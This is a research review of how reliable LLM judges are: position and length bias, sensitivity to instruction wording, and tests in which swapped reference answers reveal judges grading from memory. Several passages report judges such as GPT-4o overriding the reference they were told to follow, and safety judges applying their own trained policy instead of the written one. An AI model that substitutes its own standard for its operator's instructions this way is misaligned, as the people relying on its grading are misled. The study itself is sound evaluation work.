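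The two runs also show that o1 favored the second response. It was right in 66.2% of pairs when the correct response came second, which implies 57.4% when it came first. Subtracting the 55.3% of pairs that it got right in both orders leaves 10.9% that it got right only when the correct response came second and 2.1% only when it came first. When o1's choice depended on the order, it therefore chose the second response about five times as often as the first.

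Reasoning models can produce different verdicts on two identical prompts. This random variation would make F and S about equal, so it cannot explain the gap of 8.8 points over 2,000 pairs.

The judges that Xu and colleagues tested differed in which position they favoured. OffsetBias and the OpenAI models tended to prefer the second response, while Prometheus-7B and the Llama models preferred the first. SFRJudge-70B had almost no preference. Stronger models generally had a smaller difference in accuracy between the two runs.

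Placing the context before or after the responses can change which response position a judge favors. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four language models summarize 200 science articles from the Guardian. Four judges then compared pairs of summaries in both orders, with the article before the summaries in one layout and after them in the other. Each judge saw 1,200 pairs in each layout and had to pick a winner. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the same position in both orders.

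| Judge | Article before: first | Article before: second | Article after: first | Article after: second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

In seven of the eight cases, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with the article first. For GPT-OSS-120b with the article last, the difference was only one point. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly preferred the first summary when the article came before it, but preferred the second when the article came last.

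Xu and colleagues' sample prompt puts the context after both responses, next to the second. The preferences of o1 and OffsetBias fit the pattern that Zarei and colleagues found, but those of Prometheus-7B and the Llama models do not. Being next to the context is probably one of several influences on which response a judge prefers.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they cannot find a difference in quality. The summaries in their test were similar in length and content, so judges often had little basis for choosing between them. But the pairs on which judges changed their choice were only negligibly more similar in wording and structure than the rest, so text similarity does not predict where a judge will fail. The test also had no human labels, so it could measure verdicts that changed with order but not errors that stayed the same in both orders.

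Letting the judge declare a tie, on its own, increased disagreement between the two orders in six of the eight cases, partly because judges chose a winner in one order and a tie in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 hardly ever declared a tie, but when the article came first, its disagreement still rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, so offering the option had changed its choices between the two summaries.

In a different procedure that worked better, the judge scored four criteria separately, wrote an analysis of both summaries before comparing them, and could declare a tie. This cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with scoring the same criteria without the analysis or the tie option. However, judges declared ties in both orders in more than half of the comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%, so a developer would get fewer decisions about which summary is better.

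### Does context make position bias worse?

Xu and colleagues say that context may make position bias worse, but they did not run the same pairs without it. Zarei and colleagues found that moving the context can change the direction and size of the bias, but they also always supplied the article, so their results do not show whether the bias would be smaller without it.

The results on length do not fill the gap. Xu and colleagues grouped pairs by context length and the average length of the two responses, then averaged the results of six strong judges, including o1, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. The next two tables condense their grid, weighting each cell equally. Scores are percentages, and lengths are in tokens.

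| Response length | Up to 32 | 33–64 | 65–128 | 129–256 | Over 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent accuracy | 54 | 55 | 51 | 40 | 28 |
| Consistency | 83 | 82 | 78 | 71 | 58 |

| Context length | Up to 256 | 257–512 | 513–768 | 769–1,024 | Over 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent accuracy | 51 | 49 | 41 | 38 | 49 |
| Consistency | 71 | 78 | 71 | 76 | 76 |

The consistency of verdicts across response orders fell by 25 points from the shortest responses to the longest, but it had no clear trend with context length. Accuracy fell as contexts grew to about 1,000 tokens, then recovered in the group with the longest contexts.

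Xu and colleagues say the effects of context length and response length compound each other. With contexts over 1,024 tokens, consistent accuracy was 64% for the shortest responses and 21% for the longest. With contexts of up to 256 tokens, it was 57% for the shortest and 58% for the longest. The pattern is uneven, though, and some combinations of context and response length may contain few pairs.

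The kind of question also differs between cells. The longest responses in ContextualJudgeBench are in the conciseness pairs for question answering. Judges did worst on these pairs, partly because they prefer longer answers. Some of the apparent effect of response length therefore comes from the criterion. To separate the two, a researcher would have to lengthen the responses while keeping the same question and the same difference that decides which response is better.

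In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that position bias depended strongly on the gap in quality between the two responses and only weakly on the length of the prompt's components. Their study covered 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations on MT-Bench and DevBench. It supports treating the claim that long inputs are hard to judge as separate from the claim that judges favor responses because of their position.

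Judges can still show extreme position bias when responses are long. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the same position in both orders for 78.7% of pairs on one dataset. Random guessing would give 50%, so the model must have been choosing by position much of the time.

### Preference for longer responses

A judge can also pick the same response in both orders because it always picks the longer one. On ContextualJudgeBench, judges did well when the correct response was longer and struggled when the wrong one was longer by 128 tokens or more.

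Zarei and colleagues tested this preference by changing the length of the summaries. With the original summaries, the longer one won 74% of comparisons. The team then set a target of 10% of the article's length and had the models revise their summaries until the word counts were within a tenth of that target. The average difference in length between the winning and losing summaries fell from 13 or 14 words to about one, and the longer summary won 57% of comparisons.

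The 74% is not all bias, because a longer summary can contain more of the important facts, and the revisions may also have changed the content. Still, a difference of about 14 words was associated with a large advantage, so a developer who compares summaries of unequal length may largely be measuring length.

The position of an error within a response also matters. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a reward-model benchmark that includes RAG, found that accuracy varied with response length and error position. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) found that judges' similarity scores for two documents depended on where the documents differed, even when the documents had five sentences or fewer. Swapping the order of the responses cannot reveal this problem, because the error stays in the same part of its response.

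### Judging against very long contexts

ContextualJudgeBench has few contexts longer than several thousand tokens. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces Long-RewardBench, a benchmark with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Its tasks include answering questions about long documents, summarization and citing sources. Several models responded to each question, and an automatic measure ranked their responses. For summaries, the measure was word overlap with a reference answer, so the response labeled "better" may sometimes only be closer to the reference wording.

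The table gives accuracy on pairs, rounded to the nearest percent, for contexts of different lengths. Guessing gives 50%.

| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58 | 49 | 58 | 57 | 65 | 81 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61 | 57 | 60 | 64 | 70 | 81 | 66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75 | 60 | 45 | 33 | 46 | 37 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54 | 48 | 35 | 23 | 45 | 25 | 38 |
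| Qwen3-8B after training | 60 | 52 | 56 | 53 | 65 | 87 | 62 |

Llama-3.3-70B lost more than half of its accuracy between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B did best on the longest contexts. Because the questions differ from one length to the next, the better results of these two models do not mean that extra text helped. They do rule out the general collapse beyond 4,000 tokens that Tang and colleagues reported from a preliminary test of four models on two tasks.

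Tang and colleagues found that models given long inputs often failed to return a verdict in the required format, so scores far below 50% do not mean that a model preferred the worse response. OffsetBias-8B, which can process only about 8,000 tokens, scored 0% at every context length from 16,000 tokens up.

The training method has two stages. In the first, the passages that matter for the verdict are identified, and a strong model judges the responses from those passages alone. The judge is then trained to reach the same verdict from the full context, including the irrelevant text. In the second stage, the judge learns to favour explanations that agree with the verdict over ones that contradict it.

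All four trained models improved. Qwen3-8B rose by about 24 points on average, to slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro but still below Qwen2.5-72B, which had none of this training. Because Qwen3-8B started at 38%, learning to guess in the correct format would alone have added about 12 points. The rest of the gain suggests better judging, but it was uneven, and the trained model was still close to chance at 8,000 tokens. Its accuracy on RewardBench, which has short prompts, fell from 81.5% to 78.1%, while the other three models held steady or improved.

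*LRBench and Judge-R1* examines the judging of long texts in medicine, law and academic reviewing. Judge-R1 is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good verdicts, and it can search over several turns before deciding. It outperformed single-turn judges in every subject area and on every principle tested. This comparison alone does not separate the effects of training and search.

### Large audits of judges

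The largest audits of LLM judges mostly use tasks without supplied context. They are good evidence of how stable judges are in general, but they do not test whether a judge follows the passage it is given.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models in March and April 2026. The models, from nine providers, included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They judged pairs of responses from MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, with the newer models' built-in reasoning switched off.

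The team defined position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that went to the first response. When the judge has to choose, this equals |F − S| / 2. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B on MT-Bench. The audit also measured test-retest reliability, which is a judge's agreement with itself when it sees the same items again. Two judges combined a reliability above 0.95 with a position bias above 0.10:

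| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 |

There is no contradiction in this. A judge that always answered "A" would have perfect reliability and the largest possible position bias, 0.5.

A low position bias can also hide unstable verdicts, because preferences in opposite directions cancel out. In the test by Zarei and colleagues with the article last, GPT-OSS-120b had F = 11.3% and S = 12.3%. Its position bias was only 0.005, yet its choice depended on the order in 23.7% of pairs. A test report should therefore give both the position bias and the percentage of pairs in which the choice depends on the order.

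A judge's position bias on one task may not predict its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest position bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, the same model chose whichever summary was shown second in both orders 794 times, and whichever was shown first only once. The prompts and datasets differ, so this does not prove that the summarization task caused the bias, but it is a good reason to repeat the swap test on one's own data.

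On MT-Bench, Cohen's kappa was 34 to 41 points below the raw agreement between judge and human. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, had 84.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.49. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. But with that value, kappa would be (0.848 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.77. Their raw figure leaves out pairs that the humans called ties, and if kappa includes them, that could explain much of the difference between 0.77 and 0.49. The average gap between raw agreement and kappa was smaller on JudgeBench (24 points) and RewardBench (10 points).

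Rankings also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places, although the paper's abstract gives 14 as the largest shift. Kappa ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, so small differences on MT-Bench could move a judge several places.

Norman and colleagues found almost no link between response length and verdict on MT-Bench, with correlations below 0.011 for every judge. This is hard to reconcile with the MT-Bench votes used for *JudgeSense*, a benchmark described below, in which people chose the longer response about 70% of the time. A judge that agrees with most human votes should favour longer responses to some extent. Norman and colleagues' result is therefore weak support for ignoring length, especially in summarization.

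*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, a test of LLM judges that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each, or 15 pairs per question. The judge sees every pair in both orders. In the easy version, six models of different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, a single model wrote all six, so they were closer in quality.

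| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, easy (%) | Inconsistent pairs, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3 | 43.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 | 50.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 57.3 |

The abstract of the SAGE paper says that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the paper's results support this only for Gemini. SAGE allows ties, so a change from a win to a tie also counts as inconsistent. All 13 models did worse on the hard version of SAGE, which fits the finding by Shi and colleagues that position bias depends on the gap in quality between the responses.

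Human judgments were inconsistent on 33.2% of the hard pairs in a smaller sample of questions. Different people judged the two orders, so this figure includes disagreement between them and does not directly measure position bias.

### Changing the wording of the instructions

A judge may keep its verdict when the responses trade places but change it when the instructions use different words. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items. Each item came with two versions of the instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The judge answered each version twice. The team then subtracted its agreement with itself on identical prompts from its agreement across the two wordings:

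Effect of rewording = agreement across wordings − agreement on repeats

The subtraction keeps random variation from counting as sensitivity to wording. Claude Haiku, for example, gave the same coherence score on 99.8% of repeats but on only 79.2% of reworded prompts, an effect of −20.6 points. The averages below exclude judges whose repeat agreement was under 90%.

| Task | Average effect (percentage points) |
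|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | −18.1 |
| Judging whether a statement is true | −5.7 |
| Choosing the response people prefer | −4.5 |
| Choosing the passage more relevant to a query | −3.4 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues did not count models from the same company as independent evidence, because such models tend to share training data and methods. With that adjustment, only the effects for coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded two points, the size they considered important. The coherence result is a reason not to read much into small differences between scores on a five-point scale.

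None of the four tasks requires the judge to decide whether a supplied passage supports a response. The factual statements test general knowledge, and in the relevance task the judge evaluates the passages themselves. Rewording could affect faithfulness verdicts more or less than it affects verdicts on these tasks.

### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

Among the 13 models that Feng and colleagues tested, those with less consistent verdicts also tended to make more errors on questions with known answers (a rank correlation of 0.89). Consistency checks are therefore useful for screening out weak judges, but a judge that passes them may still be wrong.

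The altered Star Wars passage dates the film to 1977 and the novel to 1978. A judge that relied on its memory would pick "The book was published first" in either response order, on every repeat and probably with any wording of the instructions. It would be wrong every time despite having perfect consistency and no position bias.

Averaging the two orders does not help with such an error. Let m be the strength of the judge's preference for the correct response, apart from position, and let β be its pull towards the first response. Its overall preference for the correct response is m + β when that response comes first and m − β when it comes second. The average is

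½[(m + β) + (m − β)] = m

Averaging over both response orders cancels the position term but leaves m. If memory or a preference for long answers has made m negative, the average still favours the wrong response.

Many judges return only a choice, so a developer who combines the two orders has to treat a changed choice as a tie. With half credit for ties, o1 would score 55.3 + 13.0 / 2 = 61.8% on ContextualJudgeBench, the same as its mean accuracy in a single run. Combining the orders still makes the comparison fairer, because neither system gains from its place in the prompt.

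Combining the orders can also make a judge look less able to detect quality than it is. Suppose the judge's preference for the better response (m) and its bias toward the first response (β) are both 1 on the log-odds scale, where 0 means even odds. The judge then picks the better response 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 69%, from which a ranking model without a position term would estimate a preference of about 0.8 instead of 1. *OSCAR* (2026), a method for ranking models from judges' verdicts, can recover the missing strength by estimating position bias separately, but checking whether the judge prefers the right response requires other evidence. The 31.7% of pairs that o1 got wrong in both orders would still count as clear wins for the worse response.

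## Experiments in which the reference contradicts what the judge knows

Changing the text that determines the correct verdict can reveal whether a judge grades from memory, which swapping the order of the responses cannot do. The simplest such test changes the reference answer. If the new reference is false, the judge should pass a response that repeats it and fail one that gives the true answer.

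### Four cases for each question

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, ran this test on 13 judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. They drew about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (questions typed into Google), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science exam questions), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. Each question has an original reference and a swapped one, and GPT-4o wrote candidate answers to match them.

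The team made most of the swaps in one of two ways. For a random swap, they used the answer to another question in the same set, matched by type so that one person's name replaced another's. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a false answer that someone might give, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for a question about what makes up Iceland. They kept a plausible swap only if all 13 judges, queried separately, labeled it incorrect.

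One question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan, and a random swap replaced him with Bing Russell, an American actor. This gives four cases:

| Reference | Candidate's answer | Right verdict | Verdict from memory alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect | Correct |
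| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct | Incorrect |

The first two rows cannot tell a judge that reads the reference from one that ignores it. The last two can. Lee and colleagues therefore compute accuracy separately for the original references (Aₒ) and the swapped ones (Aₛ), and take the difference:

Gap = Aₒ − Aₛ

A judge that got only the last row wrong would have Aₒ = 100%, Aₛ = 50% and a gap of 50 points. A judge that always graded from memory would have a gap of 100 points.

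### How far accuracy fell

In the random-swap test, every judge scored above 92% on every question set when given the original references. With swapped references, GPT-4o's score fell from 98.5% to 49.8% on SciQ, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 97.6% to 64.2% on NQ-Open. The table gives the gap in percentage points for ten of the judges. Names ending in "think" are reasoning versions of Qwen.

| Judge | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
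|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 24.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 48.0 | 19.5 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 24.2 | 57.6 | 7.3 | 16.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 11.9 | 23.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 14.6 | 40.0 | 3.4 | 10.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
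| Qwen-3-30B-think | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

Plausible swaps did less damage. On SciQ, GPT-4o's gap was 22.0 points and Llama-3.3-70B's was 13.2. On NQ-Open, they were 13.0 and 3.5.

GPT-4o was not guessing, although its accuracy of 49.8% makes it look that way. The next table splits the SciQ results for randomly swapped references into the two cases, with four hypothetical judges at the top for comparison. Both columns show the percentage of correct verdicts.

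| Judge | Rejected the original answer | Accepted the answer matching the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the reference | 100 | 100 |
| Uses memory alone | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts only what reference and memory both support | 100 | 0 |
| Accepts what either one supports | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.1 | 30.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 23.1 | 47.1 |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 24.0 | 92.7 |
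| Qwen-3-30B-think | 74.6 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5 | 91.8 | 98.8 |

GPT-4o behaved much as if it required an answer to match both the reference and its memory. It rejected answers like "Shere Khan" that contradicted the swapped reference, but it also rejected most answers that repeated the reference. Qwen-3-4B-think came closer to accepting any answer that either the reference or its memory supported. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B scored below 50% overall, which neither rule can explain, so they must often have graded from memory alone.

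A judge like GPT-4o would mark a RAG system wrong for correctly reporting a fact that had changed since the judge's training, while a judge like Qwen-3-4B-think would pass a system that answered from its training data instead of its documents. GPT-5 made few errors, mostly of the second kind. On NQ-Open, SciQ and FreshQA, it accepted 7% to 8% of the original answers that the swapped reference contradicted, but rejected only 1% to 2% of the answers that matched that reference.

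### Are more capable judges better?

Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists as model capacity increases. Their results for models without extended reasoning support this conclusion if capacity means the number of parameters. On SciQ, the random-swap gap for Qwen-2.5 rose from 42.3 points at 7 billion parameters to 49.3 at 32 billion and 57.6 at 72 billion. The gap for Llama-3.1 narrowed slightly, from 48.0 points at 8 billion parameters to 41.1 at 70 billion.

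The conclusion is too broad for judges in general. GPT-5's largest gap was 2.8 points, which does not fit well with the statement that all the judges had substantial drops. Qwen-3-30B-think had a SciQ gap of 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the non-thinking version of the same size. Greater size also reduced the gap among the thinking models, from 40.0 to 13.8 points.

GPT-5 wrote the plausible swaps, but this probably gave it little advantage, because it did almost as well on the random swaps, which it did not write. The results suggest that extra parameters alone did not make judges follow the reference, while training for extended reasoning probably did. The thinking and ordinary Qwen models were trained differently, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of that training from the effect of reasoning while grading.

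### Evidence that stored knowledge is the cause

A judge might fail with a swapped reference for reasons unrelated to memory, such as a difference in style between the candidates. GPT-4o's instructions specified two to five sentences for an original answer but only one for a swapped answer. A judge that favoured longer answers would accept the original and reject the swapped one under either reference, showing the same gap as a judge that used its memory.

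To test whether something like a preference for longer answers explained the gap, Lee and colleagues asked each judge the questions directly. Where a judge's answer differed from the original reference, they used its answer as the swapped reference. For example, one question asked for a word meaning the separation of church and state. The original reference was "separationism", and GPT-4o answered "secularism". On NQ-Open, the gap almost disappeared. Judges could therefore grade against a changed reference when they agreed with it, and a preference for longer answers is unlikely to explain the gap.

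This control is weaker evidence that judges always put memory first. If they did, they should have been less accurate with the original references, which they disagreed with in this test, but accuracy was about the same with both sets of references. The judges may have held these beliefs too weakly to override the reference, or the two answers may have been close enough in meaning for either to seem acceptable.

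Two further results suggest that the strength of the judge's belief matters. Lee and colleagues replaced people's names with very famous or obscure ones, ranked by Wikipedia page visits, and every judge had a larger gap with the famous names. A judge knows enough about Dwayne Johnson to rule out that he played the Elephant Man, but probably has no firm belief about whether Jeong Ji-u is the father of Ramkarpal Singh. In FreshQA, the gap was small for facts that change quickly and larger for stable ones, which a model is more likely to have learned firmly. This comparison uses different questions in each group, so it shows only a correlation.

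If strong beliefs cause the problem, judges should follow even a wrong reference when they have no relevant knowledge. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, found this in a different kind of grading. Their judges checked the values that an AI agent passes to software tools, such as the ID of a rental car. No model could know these values from training. The team then replaced the right values in the references with wrong ones. On the two benchmarks whose wrong values came from real models, all four judges followed the change, accepting correct values 15 to 57 points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often.

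The same judge may therefore resist a false reference about the boiling point of water but accept one about a booking number. A judge can also defer too much to a reference when better evidence is available. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge given both an article and a reference summary appeared to rely mainly on the summary, and marked correct sentences as errors.

### Changing the instructions

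Lee and colleagues tried four ways of prompting GPT-4o to follow the reference. The table shows the gap in points under each prompt. In chain of thought, the judge writes out its reasoning before giving its verdict.

| Questions and type of swap | Standard | "Use only the reference" | Worked examples with swapped references | Chain of thought | Chain of thought, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
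| NQ-Open, random | 37.3 | 22.5 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 42.7 |
| SciQ, random | 48.7 | 34.1 | 49.2 | 66.2 | 65.4 |
| PopQA, random | 27.1 | 18.5 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| FreshQA, random | 32.8 | 21.5 | 28.4 | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| NQ-Open, plausible | 13.0 | 11.2 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| SciQ, plausible | 22.0 | 20.2 | 26.6 | 17.8 | 11.8 |
| PopQA, plausible | 10.9 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| FreshQA, plausible | 8.4 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

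The explicit instruction was the only change that helped in every row. GPT-4o was told that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and that it should not use outside knowledge to override the reference. With this instruction, the gap on SciQ was still 34.1 points. The worked examples slightly widened the gap for plausible swaps on all four question sets.

Chain of thought reduced the accuracy gap between original and swapped references for every set of plausible swaps, and for random swaps on PopQA. For random swaps on SciQ, it raised the gap from 48.7 to 66.2 points. Accuracy with the original references cannot exceed 100%, so accuracy with the swapped ones was at most 33.8%. With chain of thought, GPT-4o therefore graded from memory more often, accepting at least 32% of the original answers that the swapped references contradicted, compared with 14.5% under the standard prompt.

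On the Mowgli question, for example, GPT-4o wrote that the reference entity was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then rejected the candidate that matched the reference. Lee and colleagues read 50 random-swap cases in which chain of thought had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and found that the judge had explicitly overridden the reference in all of them. Because they chose only cases that had gone wrong, the sample doesn't show how common this failure is.

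Written reasoning hurt GPT-4o, even though the thinking models did well. Prompting a model to reason more may not change whether it treats the reference as authoritative, and GPT-4o used the extra steps to dispute the reference. Lee and colleagues suggest instead training judges on examples where the reference deliberately conflicts with their prior knowledge, but they did not test this.

### Passages and records that the judge disbelieves

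Lee and colleagues tested only question answering with short references, so their results may not carry over to judging against a whole passage or record.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) studied how models handle passages that contradict their beliefs. They first asked each model, in several wordings, about rival answers to a question, and kept the question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. They then supplied a passage that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. Contradictions lowered accuracy when the model had to answer a question using the passage alone, but hardly mattered when it only had to copy a sentence from the passage.

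A small part of the work tested GPT-4o as a judge. GPT-4o and two people graded 50 free-text answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and the people, compared with 0.90 between the two people. If chance agreement was around 0.4, the difference amounts to about three of the 50 answers, so these figures alone are weak evidence of bias.

One disagreement was over whether you can treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist. The answer in the passage was yes, with sandpaper and motor oil as the recommended treatments, and the reference was just "Yes". A model repeated the passage's claims, and GPT-4o marked its answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous, even though the instructions were to assume that the reference was correct, not to fact-check, and to ignore false details if the main answer was right. A product team would want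 to catch that answer, but as a safety problem rather than a failure to match the reference.

Sun and colleagues warn that stronger models may make judge bias worse. The evidence in their revised paper comes from GPT-5.2 answering questions, not grading answers. When GPT-5.2 had to rely on the passage alone, it was about 31 points less accurate if the passage implausibly contradicted what it knew than if the passage agreed with it. They call this the largest such gap of any model they tested, but they also report a gap of about 46 points for Qwen2.5-14B.

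In another cited result, GPT-5.2 instead relied too heavily on the text. When it had to ignore the passage and answer from its training, a plausible contradiction in the passage cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%. The direct test of GPT-5 as a judge is better evidence than either result and much more encouraging, although it covers only short references.

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges on a task closer to contextual evaluation. Nine models turned small sets of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Some sets were true, and others were made counterfactual by swapping names, places or dates for others of the same type. Judges then scored each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the supplied facts. One counterfactual set dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout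 instead wrote the true date, 1620, which a judge must count as an error.

Kimi K3 scored texts from counterfactual records 0.05 points lower than texts from matching true records, while DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview scored them 0.18 points lower. Both judges scored the same texts, so changing the judge more than tripled the apparent effect. Kimi was the more reliable judge. On 108 texts that the team had not used to tune the instructions, its weighted kappa with human scores was 0.71, compared with 0.35 for DeepSeek.

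Kimi was also biased toward texts from true records. Compared with the human scores, it overrated them by 0.35 points and texts from counterfactual records by 0.16. The 0.19-point difference is small on a five-point scale and much milder than GPT-4o's bias with swapped references, but it is nearly four times the 0.05-point effect that Kimi was supposed to measure.

Telling the judge which records were counterfactual did not fix the problem. DeepSeek became more lenient, mainly towards texts from counterfactual records, and its weighted kappa with human scores fell from 0.59 to 0.50 on the sample used for tuning. Kimi's scores hardly changed.

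### Judges that keep to their own safety policy

A judge can also have fixed views about the grading standard itself. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 judges to classify requests to a chatbot as safe or unsafe under a written policy. The judges included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models built for safety checks. The team either added facts about a request or changed the policy.

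To test added facts, they collected 194 English requests containing slang or references to events after July 2024, and supplied an explanation of each unfamiliar term. "Learn Chinese", for example, had become a taunt aimed at underperforming athletes. The explanations raised the judges' average F1 score, which penalizes both missed unsafe requests and false alarms, by 0.06, or about 10%. The explanations brought no consistent benefit on 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, where the judges probably knew most of the regional terms already. Judges also changed their verdicts more often when a request contained rare words. This fits the results with famous and obscure names, where judges also used the supplied text more when they knew less.

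Changing the policy affected the judges' verdicts less than it should have. One new policy made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a sensitive category unsafe, even in a neutral request for information. On the multilingual requests, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, although more than 15% should have changed under the new policies. Judged by the original policy, they were about as accurate without it in the prompt as with it. They had apparently learned a similar policy in training, and an ordinary accuracy test could not have shown whether they were using the one in the prompt.

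The judges could follow a strange rule when it did not conflict with their training. Under a policy that treated only ball sports as unsafe, most judges correctly classified more than 95% of a set of sports and non-sports texts. When the team applied the same rule to the multilingual requests, all of which should have counted as safe, the Claude models and the small model Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% wrong. They still flagged requests that were harmful in the ordinary sense.

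In another test, Alloula and colleagues removed the word "safety" and asked the judges to sort the same requests into "category 1" and "category 2" under the same definitions. The judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to a new policy, but the new wording did not consistently improve accuracy. On the multilingual requests, it raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe items) from 57.5% to 68.1% under the policy on self-harm and sexual content. When the judges assessed the chatbot's reply as well as the request, it lowered balanced accuracy under the stricter policy from 68.4% to 49.4%.

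Some resistance to new policies may be deliberate, since a safety filter that followed any redefinition would be easy to defeat. The count of changed verdicts is also a flawed measure, because a judge that was already stricter than the original policy would have fewer verdicts to change. Still, a company with its own policy would want to know if a judge was applying a different one. General accuracy would not have revealed this, because a judge's agreement with human labels had no consistent relation to how readily it adapted to a new policy.

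### When the answer key is wrong

It may be sensible to reject a reference that names Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy. A human grader would suspect a mistake in the answer key, since real answer keys contain mistakes. The larger gaps for random swaps are consistent with judges suspecting the same thing, because they overrode absurd references more often than merely false ones.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that, of 624 answers graded against references, 66 were judged too strictly and five too leniently. Most of the strict errors occurred because the references omitted a correct answer. For 26 answers that were marked wrong against the references but that human annotators judged right, judges that saw only the references gave average scores of about 0.3, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

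*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports one case in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, reasonably overrode the reference. It was the only override the researchers found in the 30 verdicts they checked. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference dealt with the casting of the 2003 film. The judge accepted a response that answered a more obvious reading of the question by explaining that the boy and girl are unnamed.

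These cases justify only one of the two behaviors found in the swapped-reference test. Accepting a correct answer that the key omits can compensate for an incomplete key. Rejecting an answer that matches the key, as GPT-4o usually did on SciQ, is much harder to justify because lenient errors were so rare in that sample. In RAG, even the first behavior is a problem, because it gives credit to answers that are true but unsupported by the retrieved context.

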